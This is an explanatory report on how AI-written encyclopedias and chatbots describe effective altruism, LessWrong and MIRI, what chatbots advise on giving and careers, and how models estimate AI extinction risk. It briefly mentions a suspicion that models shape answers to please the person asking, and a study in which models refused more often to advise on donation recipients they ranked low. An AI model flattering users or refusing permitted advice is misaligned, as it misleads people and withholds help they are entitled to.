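The researchers also had GPT-5-mini write on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects. They compared the results with articles on the same subjects from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI.

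| Measure | GPT-5-mini from memory | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Wikipedia supports | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Claims Wikipedia refutes | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Claims other sites support | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia's vocabulary, from 0 to 1 | 0.256 | 0.493 |
| Average length | 2,016 words | 7,376 words |

Saeed and Razniewski take this as evidence that staying close to Wikipedia's text doesn't make an encyclopedia more accurate. The comparison is less clear because a Grokipedia article is nearly four times as long. It has more room for true details that Wikipedia doesn't mention, which the checker would have marked as unverifiable. The refuted claims are better evidence against Grokipedia, though they were rare in both encyclopedias.

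The similarity scores are more useful for tracing Wikipedia's influence. GPT-5-mini didn't recite Wikipedia's articles on these subjects, even though they are detailed and it was probably trained on many copies of them. Its overlap with Wikipedia in three-word sequences was only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.079 for Grokipedia. A long run of Wikipedia's words in an article by GPT-5-mini is therefore unusual enough to need explaining.

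### Slanted instructions

In another experiment, the researchers told all three models to write as a neutral scientific author, a left-leaning one or a conservative one. The subjects came from the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia and ancient Babylon. The researchers then counted words from 24 lists, including a list of terms critical of colonialism.

The instructions changed the framing but had little effect on accuracy. In the articles on Dutch colonisation, left-leaning versions used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" more often than conservative versions, by 5.6 uses per 1,000 words. On civil rights, the left-leaning versions gave more space to grassroots organisers, while the conservative versions gave more to Lincoln and Congress. Among claims that Wikipedia either supported or refuted, the supported share differed by at most 3.6 percentage points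 between versions by the same model on the same topic.

Some of the word lists are crude. The conservative list for civil rights includes "dr" and "king", so every mention of Dr. Martin Luther King raises an article's conservative score. The section headings are better evidence. GPT-5-mini's headings hardly overlapped between differently slanted versions of an article on the same subject, while Llama mostly kept the same ones. At least GPT-5-mini, then, can write several quite different articles from the same memory, depending partly on its instructions.

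### The articles on these movements

A close reading of about a dozen articles can show what one article includes and another leaves out, but not how models usually describe these movements. GPT-5-mini wrote LLMpedia's *Effective altruism*, and DeepSeek wrote one of the site's two versions of *LessWrong*. The site doesn't credit the other version to any model.

GPT-5-mini also wrote LLMpedia's articles *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, in 2000. DeepSeek wrote its own versions of both articles, and Llama wrote a third version of *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

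The Wikipedia rows in the table summarise its late-2026 articles.

| Article | Opening | Criticisms | Notable omissions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's *Effective altruism* | A movement for "impartially calculating benefits and prioritizing causes" | FTX, sexual misconduct, neglect of political change, rich donors' influence | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini's *Effective altruism* | A movement that uses evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help | Measurement problems, moral demands, distributive justice, rich donors' influence, abstract long-term scenarios | FTX's collapse, sexual misconduct | Links John Rawls, a critic of utilitarianism, with utilitarian arguments |
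| Wikipedia's *LessWrong* | A community blog and forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI | Roko's basilisk, neoreaction, the Zizians | – | – |
| DeepSeek's *LessWrong* | A community blog and forum about rationality and existential risk | Insularity, deference to founders, speculation, jargon | The basilisk, neoreaction, the Zizians | Traces the site partly to discussions of a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky began a year after the launch |
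| Uncredited *LessWrong* | An online community and forum about rationality, decision theory and AI alignment | Insularity, recruitment, standards of reasoning | The basilisk, neoreaction, the Zizians | Calls effective altruism an organisation |
| GPT-5-mini's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* | A writer and researcher known for AI safety and rationality | Tone, forecasts of catastrophe, neglect of short-term risks | The basilisk, his call for a moratorium on training large AI models | None obvious |
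| DeepSeek's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* | An AI researcher and writer known for AI safety and rationality | None in detail, though it calls him "often controversial" | The basilisk, his critics' arguments | None obvious |
| Llama's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* | A "prominent figure" in AI and rationality | Excessive pessimism about AI | The basilisk, his call for a moratorium | Doubtful claim that he supports Ayn Rand's philosophy, Objectivism |
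| GPT-5-mini's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | A non-profit that aims to reduce existential risk from AI | Speculative priorities, methods, transparency, fundraising | Its earlier name, the Singularity Institute | Two wrong founders; says MIRI emerged from forums linked to LessWrong |
| DeepSeek's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | A non-profit that aims to make advanced AI benefit humanity | Assumptions about the timing and nature of advanced AI | The names of any critics | Says MIRI emerged from LessWrong |

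### The opening sentences

The clearest resemblance to Wikipedia is in the first sentence of GPT-5-mini's article on effective altruism, which describes a "philosophical and social movement that advocates using evidence and reason". Wikipedia still opens with the first half of that phrase, and it also used the second half until editors changed the definition.

The model could have learned the words about evidence and reason from the movement itself. The rest of the sentence more likely came from Wikipedia, because the Centre for Effective Altruism calls effective altruism an intellectual and practical project, according to the EA Forum's *Definition of effective altruism*.

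GPT-5-mini continues with "to determine the most effective ways to improve the lives of others". DeepSeek's article on LessWrong describes effective altruism as applying "evidence and reason to determine the most effective ways to benefit others". The two share ten words in a row, including several that aren't in the centre's definition or in Wikipedia's from February 2024, so the models probably learned the phrase from a common source. An older version of the Wikipedia article is a good candidate, and anyone could check this in its edit history. Neither article uses "impartially calculating benefits", so there's no sign that the newer definition reached these models.

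Other similarities are weaker evidence. LLMpedia's articles have a short introduction, a box of basic facts and a list of categories, but the researchers' prompt asked for or suggested all of these. The models chose their own headings, and most of these articles have a section on criticism near the end, but the prompt for the headings may have encouraged this too.

Two models can also make the same mistake without having learned it from the same source. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek both trace MIRI, which dates from 2000, to discussions connected with LessWrong, which opened in 2009. They might have learned this from the same faulty page, but DeepSeek's article on LessWrong has the order right, with MIRI launching the site. It seems more likely that both models had learned that the two were closely connected and guessed wrongly about which came first.

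GPT-5-mini's article on MIRI wrongly lists Louie Helm and Brian Tomasik as founders alongside Yudkowsky. Llama's article names Brian and Sabine Atkins instead of Helm and Tomasik, which matches the usual account, and DeepSeek's names only Yudkowsky. GPT-5-mini may have reproduced the first name Brian correctly but attached the surname of another person connected with AI safety.

### The missing controversies

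GPT-5-mini's article on effective altruism lists Sam Bankman-Fried among donors and entrepreneurs who have engaged with the movement, between the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the investor Peter Thiel. The article doesn't mention fraud or the collapse of FTX, so a reader who knew nothing else about Bankman-Fried would take him for an ordinary rich supporter.

GPT-5-mini left the collapse of FTX out of its article on the movement, even though its other LLMpedia articles describe it. Its *Sam Bankman-Fried* covers the investigations, his arrest in the Bahamas and his conviction, and mentions his links to effective altruism, but wrongly names his mother as Joan Robinson instead of Barbara Fried. Its *FTX* covers the run on withdrawals and the bankruptcy in detail.

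LLMpedia's two versions of *Centre for Effective Altruism* treat FTX differently. GPT-5-mini's version lists Bankman-Fried as one of three key people and refers to donor scandals "similar to those involving Sam Bankman-Fried", as if his were an example from somewhere else. DeepSeek's version covers the FTX scandal in its section on criticism and again in its section on funding, where it describes a financial crisis after the collapse. So a model can give FTX a prominent place when it writes about the movement from memory.

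DeepSeek's article on LessWrong was much gentler. Its criticisms would be familiar to many of the forum's own users, and it adds that debates about them often take place on Slate Star Codex and its successor, blogs from the same community. The uncredited version names *The Atlantic*, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* in connection with the forum's critics but doesn't explain what any of them wrote. Neither LLMpedia article mentions the basilisk, neoreaction or the Zizians, although Wikipedia's introduction names all three.

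Llama's description of Yudkowsky is the most specific about criticism. It names the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks as people who find him too pessimistic. GPT-5-mini's description has a whole section on controversy but attributes most of it to unnamed people at universities, companies and magazines, so it can tell a reader less than one sentence that gives names and an argument.

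### Possible explanations

The length of the articles doesn't explain why FTX is missing. Wikipedia's main passage on FTX takes up a share of its article that would come to about 40 words in GPT-5-mini's article of roughly 700, and Wikipedia's introduction covers FTX in fewer words than that.

Training dates can explain some omissions. The Zizians may have become widely known too late to appear in some of these models' training data. But the basilisk is much older, and GPT-5-mini's other articles show that its training text covered FTX's collapse. Llama's training data ran to December 2023, according to *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a page by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware. Yudkowsky had called for a moratorium in *Time* nine months earlier, but Llama's article doesn't mention it.

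A model that can answer questions about an event may still describe the movement mainly as older pages did, because so many of those pages were in its training text. GPT-5-mini uses "Open Philanthropy Project", an old name for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and its definition of effective altruism is also older than Wikipedia's current one. If it learned its general picture of the movement from text written before November 2022, that picture wouldn't include FTX's collapse.

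The prompt probably explains much of the vagueness. A writer who must fit several proper nouns into every sentence will be tempted to add irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini mentions "Jared Diamond‑style historical analysis" in its criticism of effective altruism, and its article on the centre repeatedly compares one organisation with another, apparently just to include a name. But the demand for names doesn't explain why FTX is missing, since it should have made FTX more likely to appear. The mistaken article on "EA", which has hardly any names in its main text, also omits FTX.

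Model size is another possible explanation. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and a larger model might better judge which facts matter most. But DeepSeek's model is much larger than Llama's, and it wrote the mildest article on Yudkowsky. More time to reason might not help, since a larger reasoning budget raised GPT-5-mini's share of refuted claims from 4.5% to 8.2% in a trial on 500 articles.

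Training towards even-handedness could also have made the models less likely to connect a movement with a crime or an extremist ideology. This would fit the polite, general criticism in most of these articles. It fits less well with DeepSeek's account of the centre, or with GPT-5-mini's description of Bankman-Fried's conviction in an article about him. Perhaps models will report a scandal when writing about the main person involved, but are less likely to connect it with everyone associated with that person.

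LLMpedia can't separate these explanations, because each model wrote each article only once under each set of instructions, and only after its chatbot training. As Saeed and Razniewski point out, an omission doesn't show that a model lacks the fact. A researcher could have each model write the effective altruism article a hundred times, with and without the demand for names, and count how often FTX appears. Llama would be especially useful for testing the effect of chatbot training, because Meta has published base models from the same family. If a base model regularly mentioned FTX in its introduction and the chatbot didn't, the chatbot training would be the likely cause.

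## What chatbots answer about giving, careers and AI risk

When people ask chatbots where to give money or which jobs do the most good, the answers often draw on effective altruism, sometimes by name. Chatbots also give very similar estimates, about 10%, of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Researchers have hardly studied what chatbots say when people ask about effective altruism itself.

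### Two questions for ten configurations

*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, describes a quick test of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The writer ran some models at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of ten configurations, and asked each configuration two questions on 9 May 2026. The first was "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" The second was "What are the best jobs for a person to take, morally speaking?", with a request to pick an answer even though people disagree. Without that request, the models usually avoided giving concrete advice.

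The writer then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how openly it relied on effective altruism.

| Score | What the answer did | Money question | Jobs question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Endorsed effective altruism by name | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Endorsed its principles without the name | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | Drew favourably on a framework or organisation linked to it | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | None of these | 3 | 0 |

Five of the ten chatbots answered the money question according to the movement's principles, and seven answered the jobs question that way. Answers that scored 1 often mentioned GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement.

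When asked about giving money, eight configurations put effective global health charities first. Only three mentioned animal welfare, and all three ranked it second. On jobs, seven placed work on catastrophic AI risk in the top two, counting ties, and the same seven also placed work on other catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, in the top two.

Seven also suggested earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate more), but ranked it only fourth or fifth. The scoring didn't cover whether any answer mentioned Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill had encouraged to earn to give.

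The three answers that scored 0 on the money question still resembled the movement's advice, since all of them put global health first or second. According to the post, two of them also ranked AI risk highly, which is a generous description because one placed it third out of four and the other placed it last.

The scores also varied a lot. Gemini 3 on its fast setting scored 0 on money and 3 on jobs. With only one answer per question, it's unclear how much of this was chance. A commenter who tried the questions in French and Spanish found that language made little difference, but that there was a surprising amount of variation between attempts.

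### Objections from the forum

Five days after the test, the writer added a warning that the results were more sensitive to wording than they had first seemed. By then, several commenters had raised doubts.

Personalization could have affected the answers even though the writer used private chats, because Claude can still read a user's custom instructions in that mode. A commenter therefore sent the money question to all the same models and a few more through OpenRouter, a service that gives direct access to many developers' models, and consistently got the same sort of answer.

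Another commenter suspected that models can tell who is asking from how they write, and shape their answers to please that person. The writer's mother, who gives mainly to local or Catholic charities, then asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in her own words how they would give away some money. ChatGPT scored 1, Claude 2 and Gemini 0. The writer judged the answers she received clearly less typical of the movement, although their average of 1.0 isn't far below the original ten's average of 1.4.

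After further trials, the writer attributed most of the difference to the free version of ChatGPT, because the original test had used only versions that reason for longer. The wording also had some effect, as models sounded less like effective altruists when the question addressed them by name or asked what they would "do" with the money instead of where they would give it.

The most serious objection concerned models' training data. The commenter argued that hardly anyone asks where to give money or which job is most moral without some personal context, and that perhaps most of the good writing that treats such questions in general terms comes from effective altruists or people close to them. A model that gave the most common answer would then sound like an effective altruist. The commenter suggested testing models with a more natural message, from a parent whose son had just been to hospital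 and who wanted to do more for families without the same options. In a couple of tries, Gemini's replies contained nothing like effective altruism.

The writer replied that the original questions left plenty of room for partiality. A model could have favoured an AI-related cause because it is an AI, or a cause its owners care about, so the writer found it interesting that models defaulted to something fairly impartial. This is a fair description of the answers, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a model would learn an impartial default from general writing about giving if most of that writing is impartial.

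Some chatbot answers about religious giving reflected effective altruism. When a commenter asked Claude about tzedakah, the charity that Jewish tradition requires, and sadaqah, voluntary giving in Islam, roughly one paragraph in six did so. On tzedakah, for instance, Claude suggested giving most of the money to one's own community and reserving a meaningful portion for high-impact global causes. ChatGPT put that portion at 10% to 20%. Claude's answer about zakat, the giving that Islam makes obligatory, included none of the movement's ideas.

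### Charities, Africa and animals

An earlier test on the same forum used questions more like those an ordinary donor might type. *Answer Engine Optimisation* describes a one-hour exercise from January 2026 in which two people asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok six short questions. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched evidence-based charity recommendations.

| Question about | Average score |
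|---|---|
| The best charities in the world | 4.3 |
| The best charities to help others | 4.2 |
| The most impactful charities | 3.5 |
| How to help more people | 3.2 |
| The best non-profits in Africa | 2.2 |
| How to help animals | 1.3 |

When asked about the "best" charities, the chatbots reliably named GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. But all three devoted at least a third of their responses to local charities and causes the user cares about. Grok averaged 3.7, ahead of Gemini at 2.9 and ChatGPT at 2.8, but it had one of the lower totals in the May test, so neither ranking of the companies looks dependable.

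The word "impactful" did worse than "best", which is odd because effective altruists favour it. Retrieval may be the reason. ChatGPT took much of its answer about impactful charities from a single website of doubtful quality. The testers thought the page's plain-English address and clear headings had helped ChatGPT find it. Its answer on Africa also relied heavily on one page, and the link it gave was broken. The testers thought ChatGPT was recalling the page from an earlier crawl, but it could also have invented the address. Gemini and Grok mostly listed Africa's largest non-profits and seemed to treat size as a sign of quality.

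A search tool can therefore override what a model has learned about giving, and a page whose title clearly names the user's subject may have a good chance of doing so. The testers advised charities to publish pages that match donors' questions. An encyclopedia article called "Effective altruism" lacks this advantage when someone asks how to help animals.

The animal question scored lowest because the chatbots wrote about pets and wildlife and barely mentioned farms. When the testers asked why, all three cited figures on the number of farmed animals and sources close to the movement. The models had this information but left it out, as GPT-5-mini did with FTX in the articles it wrote from memory. They seem to have absorbed effective altruism's views on malaria much more thoroughly than its views on farmed animals, which are also one of its main causes. A commenter on the May post asked Gemini,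 ChatGPT, Mistral and later DeepSeek how they would distribute a million dollars, and none gave anything to animals.

There is also a little evidence from models working as agents. In the AI Village, a project described in AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*, four AI agents, each with its own computer, spent 30 days raising money for a charity of their choice. On the first day they picked Helen Keller International, one of the charities that the January testers counted as a good recommendation. They raised $1,481 for it and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

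In 2026 the Village's agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders instead. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote on the EA Forum that emergency medical care was among the highest-impact uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis", but didn't name any such analysis. Doctors Without Borders isn't one of GiveWell's top charities. The agent may have added the phrase because it was writing for effective altruists, so the movement's vocabulary in an answer is weak evidence that the answer also uses its reasoning.

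### Where the habit might come from

The May post's writer doubted that developers sympathetic to effective altruism had trained their models to favor it, because Claude favored it no more than ChatGPT or Gemini did. The scores support the comparison. Over six answers each, Claude and Gemini both scored 11 points out of 18, and OpenAI's models scored 9. The writer concluded that the movement's answers to some broad moral questions have become a sort of common sense.

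A comparison between American companies can't rule out an influence they share. *Inside OpenAI's Ideological Echo Chamber*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, argues that effective altruism is such an influence, pervading OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Chinese models are a better check. A commenter who tried DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi in English got similar answers, with DeepSeek recommending funds run by GiveWell and by Animal Charity Evaluators. This suggests that the similarity comes from training text, although Chinese developers might have trained their models on American chatbots' answers.

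Models may also favour efficiency for reasons unconnected with the movement. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes an experiment in which models allocated resources and researchers measured the fairness of the allocations and the return on spending. When the researchers restricted the models to a short rationale or a single sentence, the allocations became less fair and more productive. A model with this tendency might compare charities by cost per life saved, wherever the idea appeared in its training data. But the tendency wouldn't explain why the answers mention GiveWell, and it doesn't fit neatly with the May test, in which models that reasoned for longer tended to sound more like effective altruists.

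The rationalist community may have had a similar influence. Another commenter says that Claude and Grok recommend bloggers close to the rationalists and tend to favor functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped develop, over theories of rational choice that are more popular with academic specialists. The commenter gives no counts. If the pattern is real, Wikipedia is an unlikely source, because its article on LessWrong gives readers little reason to admire the forum's writers.

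All these habits are more likely to come from the movements' own forums than from encyclopedias, because the forums are full of advice about where to give and what work to do, and encyclopedias aren't supposed to give advice.

### A shared estimate of AI risk

The largest study of chatbots' views on AI safety, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), is much more systematic than the forum tests. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question's wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so Kauk could compare the two sets of answers. The models had no web access and answered five times at each reasoning setting.

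| Measure | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' figures are close together partly because each is the mean of five runs, while each researcher answered once. Based on the study's reliability figures, single runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. A user who asks several chatbots could easily conclude, wrongly, that experts agree on about 10%.

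More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models', but no higher. More reasoning barely changed the estimate but widened the models' stated uncertainty, mostly upwards. Maximum reasoning added 2.7 percentage points to the upper bound compared with medium reasoning.

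Kauk also asked for the most likely cause of extinction and offered four options: malicious use, competitive pressure, failures within organisations, and loss of control over AI. The models chose loss of control, the central worry of alignment researchers, in 88% of answers. The question may have encouraged this choice, though, because an AI that escapes human control could cause extinction more easily than a careless company could.

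Kauk thinks the estimates probably reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by later training, and are unlikely to be independent judgements. In 18% of answers, the explanation mentioned experts, researchers, surveys or the like. The published survey may have been in the training data, but the models' 10% falls between the researchers' median and mean, so they didn't simply repeat the median. Few models went above 16%, whereas Yudkowsky, one of the movement's gloomiest writers, thinks a catastrophe very likely.

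Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American models. The statistical evidence for a regional difference is weak overall, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists at American companies have made their chatbots express unusual concern about AI.

Post-training could still have changed the 10% figure. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave models an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B mostly scored within the normal human range. Meta's chatbot version scored significantly lower on three of the four scales, including safety. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text, so the lower scores must have come from post-training. Asking both versions Kauk's question would show whether the 10% also came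 from post-training.

### Using a movement's ideas and describing the movement

Wikipedia's introduction to effective altruism names FTX but no charities. In the forum tests, chatbots' advice on giving is nearly the reverse, naming many charities and generally favouring the movement's methods. If models had picked up Wikipedia's framing, one might expect them to be warier.

Using a movement's ideas is different from describing the movement, and this distinction resolves most of the puzzle. A chatbot can recommend malaria nets because they save lives cheaply and still begin with the fraud when asked what effective altruism is. Similarly, many psychologists use ideas that started with Freud but would describe him quite harshly. The advice and the description also come from different text. Advice on giving draws on charity evaluations and guidance for donors, while descriptions of the movement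 draw on encyclopedias, newspaper profiles and arguments about it. Wikipedia could therefore have a considerable effect on the description and almost no effect on the advice.

The closest thing to a test of how chatbots describe effective altruism is a single exchange posted on social media, in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini each said whether they considered themselves effective altruists. Claude said it found some of the movement's core commitments appealing but declined the label. ChatGPT and Gemini said they have no personal beliefs and so can't be effective altruists, although ChatGPT offered to explain, apply or criticise the movement's ideas.

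Claude described effective altruism as "using evidence and reason to figure out how to do the most good". This resembles Wikipedia's old definition, but the wording is too common to trace. Claude also mentioned three criticisms: too much weight on what can be measured, long-term priorities that crowd out present needs, and the concentration of influence. ChatGPT's list was similar. Neither mentioned FTX or sexual misconduct, and GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia article on the movement also omitted both. One exchange proves little, and a question about a chatbot's own identity doesn't require a full history of the movement.

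No one seems to have published a comparison of how chatbots answer "What is effective altruism?" or "Is effective altruism a cult?" Research on religion has gone further. *AIs don't like religion* (Vigliarolo, 2026) reports on a benchmark from a consortium of religious universities. Leading models used secular reasoning on ethical questions unless the user brought up religion, and they were negative about Jehovah's Witnesses in particular. Testing only which ideas the models used would have missed their negativity about this group.

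How a model describes an organisation could also affect its advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, which the paper doesn't name. The researchers asked which had the most positive impact on the world. In separate chats, they posed as a lottery winner and asked which should get $1,000. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This isn't very surprising, since the questions are nearly the same for anyone who thinks donations should do good. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. Their preferences had small and inconsistent effects on other work, such as a reading test with prize money for the recipient.

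If Wikipedia's coverage made a model's answers less favourable to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the model might steer donors away from the centre while still recommending malaria nets using the movement's reasoning. A version of this experiment with named organisations could detect that. It would include organisations that carry the movement's name, others that share its methods but are better known for their own work, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, and unconnected charities of similar size. Researchers could then ask the same models to describe each organisation in a few sentences, with search on and off.

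The cult question would be a useful addition because Wikipedia treats the comparison to a cult as a main criticism of the rationalist community but not of effective altruism. If chatbots with search switched off mentioned the comparison for rationalists but not for effective altruists, their answers would match Wikipedia's treatment. Newspapers may make the same distinction, so a researcher would have to count how often the press compares each group to a cult before attributing the pattern to Wikipedia.

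## Grokipedia, an AI-written rival to Wikipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that the language model Grok writes and edits. Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025, presenting it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Grokipedia copied much of its text from Wikipedia, and Grok mainly rewrote material on contested subjects. Other companies' chatbots sometimes cite Grokipedia, so its account of effective altruism or AI safety could reach people who have never visited the site.

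### What Musk promised and what xAI built

Musk had complained about Wikipedia for years, calling it "Wokepedia" and an "extension of legacy media propaganda". At a conference in September 2025, he described how Grok drew on Wikipedia and other sources to build a fuller picture of the world. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, suggested publishing the result as an encyclopedia.

Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". He also called Grokipedia a necessary step towards xAI's goal of understanding the universe, according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. The site opened with about 885,000 articles. A day later, Musk predicted that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, contrasted this claim with the site's articles,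 which were often near copies of Wikipedia's.

Musk said that the copying was deliberate and that xAI had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Some articles are almost identical to Wikipedia's, with a notice of its Creative Commons licence at the bottom and a log of Grok's changes. Grok wrote others from scratch, and those have no licence notice.

Readers can't edit Grokipedia articles directly, but they can mark a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. In the site's first months, Grok typically took about three minutes to decide. Wikipedia editors, by contrast, discussed SoerenMind's rewrite of the AI alignment article for months.

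Grok also proposes changes and then approves them. By early 2026 it was making more than three-quarters of all suggested changes, according to an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research institute, reported in Columbia Journalism Review.

### The halt in April and the restart in September

Grokipedia had grown to about six million articles when it stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, traced the halt to about 24 April 2026. That day, Grok approved 12 suggested edits to the ChatGPT article, and it left every later one "in review". Across 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits, the researchers found no decisions from the following three months and about 13,000 suggestions still waiting.

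To check whether Grok was merely avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding SpaceX's stock market flotation of 12 June to the company's article, but nothing happened. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and the main text was the same in all of them.

Grokipedia's public log of past edits also had errors. The site's software attaches each suggested edit to a particular passage, and a mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have removed many of those passages. The log then relabelled accepted edits as rejected. Nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their content. A researcher using the log to check which edits Grok had accepted to an article on effective altruism could therefore mistake accepted edits for rejected ones.

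Grokipedia resumed activity in late September, although some work from November still assumes it is frozen. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report dated 30 September, says that Grok had begun rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions. Version 0.3 of the site came out the same day. Grokipedia's articles may still have missed about five months in which AI changed very fast.

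### How much of it is Wikipedia

The most complete comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia is *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), which covers nearly all of Grokipedia as it was at launch. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 articles and matched them to Wikipedia's text from the same week. They split each article into overlapping 250-token passages, used a small model to turn each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and measured how similar the embeddings were. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, but did the study independently.

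Wikipedia's licence appeared on 56% of the articles, and these had an average similarity to the originals of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The articles without the licence averaged 0.77. Two independent articles on the same subject would also score well above zero because they discuss the same things, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the words are the same.

Some of the unlicensed articles were also copies. The article on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's text, including the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". A shared error like this is much stronger evidence of copying than a similarity score.

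Grokipedia had articles on 2,056 of the topics that Wikipedia categorises as controversial. These articles had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles, and only about 7% of them carried the licence.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, studied which articles were more likely to be rewritten, counting any article without the licence notice as rewritten. The best predictor was the number of references in the Wikipedia original. Recent edits, and reverts (edits that undo someone else's), also made a rewrite more likely. When the researchers allowed for these factors, popular pages were more likely than obscure ones to remain unchanged.

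In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), Yasseri and Mohammadi compared 17,790 matched pairs of articles, drawn from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited. They found the same split between Grokipedia articles that stayed close to Wikipedia in meaning and style and those that diverged sharply. Trinity College Dublin, where some of the research took place, called the published version the largest academic analysis of Grokipedia, though Triedman and Mantzarlis had compared about fifty times as many articles.

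Triedman and Mantzarlis counted about twice as many citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, while Yasseri and Mohammadi found fewer references per word. Both findings can be true because Grokipedia's articles are much longer.

Grokipedia and Wikipedia differ more clearly in their choice of sources. Sites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable supplied 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it. But academic sites made up 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

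Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok. Grokipedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites one in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and a claim from Grok's reply ended up in the article's first section. Someone with a grudge against effective altruism could in principle do the same, and the citation would look like any other unless a reader clicked on it.

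### Which way it leans

Researchers agree that Grokipedia's politics differ from Wikipedia's but describe the difference in several ways. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, audited articles on government ministers and similar figures around the world, and Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, studied American politicians. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier studies that measured slant.

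| Study | Articles compared | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasseri and Mohammadi | 17,790 pairs | Political leaning of the news media cited | Grokipedia's sources lean further right in the articles that differ most |
| Hadad and colleagues | 395 pairs on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories | Share of sentences in the introduction that praise the subject or dwell on conflict | Mostly similar, with more praise for some figures on the American right |
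| Vlahos and colleagues | 1,394 pairs on members of governments | Neutrality ratings from four language models | Grokipedia favours the economic right, Wikipedia favours social liberals |
| Koch and Posztos | 1,614 pairs on US politicians | Whether each sentence's author seems to support conservatives or liberals | Conservatives' biographies move right, the most liberal politicians' move left |

The study by Hadad and colleagues comes closest to measuring framing. After excluding 21 pages with very short introductions, they had a language model classify each sentence in the remaining introductions. Praise scores on the two encyclopedias correlated at 0.47 to 0.65, depending on the subject area, so an article that was flattering on one site tended to be flattering on the other. The exceptions included Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, whose Grokipedia introductions had more praise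 and less about disputes than their Wikipedia ones.

Vlahos and colleagues gave whole articles about politicians to Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, which rated each one on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. These percentages depend heavily on which model does the rating, since Claude rated only a quarter of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. The ranking is more dependable, because all four models rated Grokipedia as more biased. That includes Grok, which wrote Grokipedia's articles, though its ratings of the two sites were very close.

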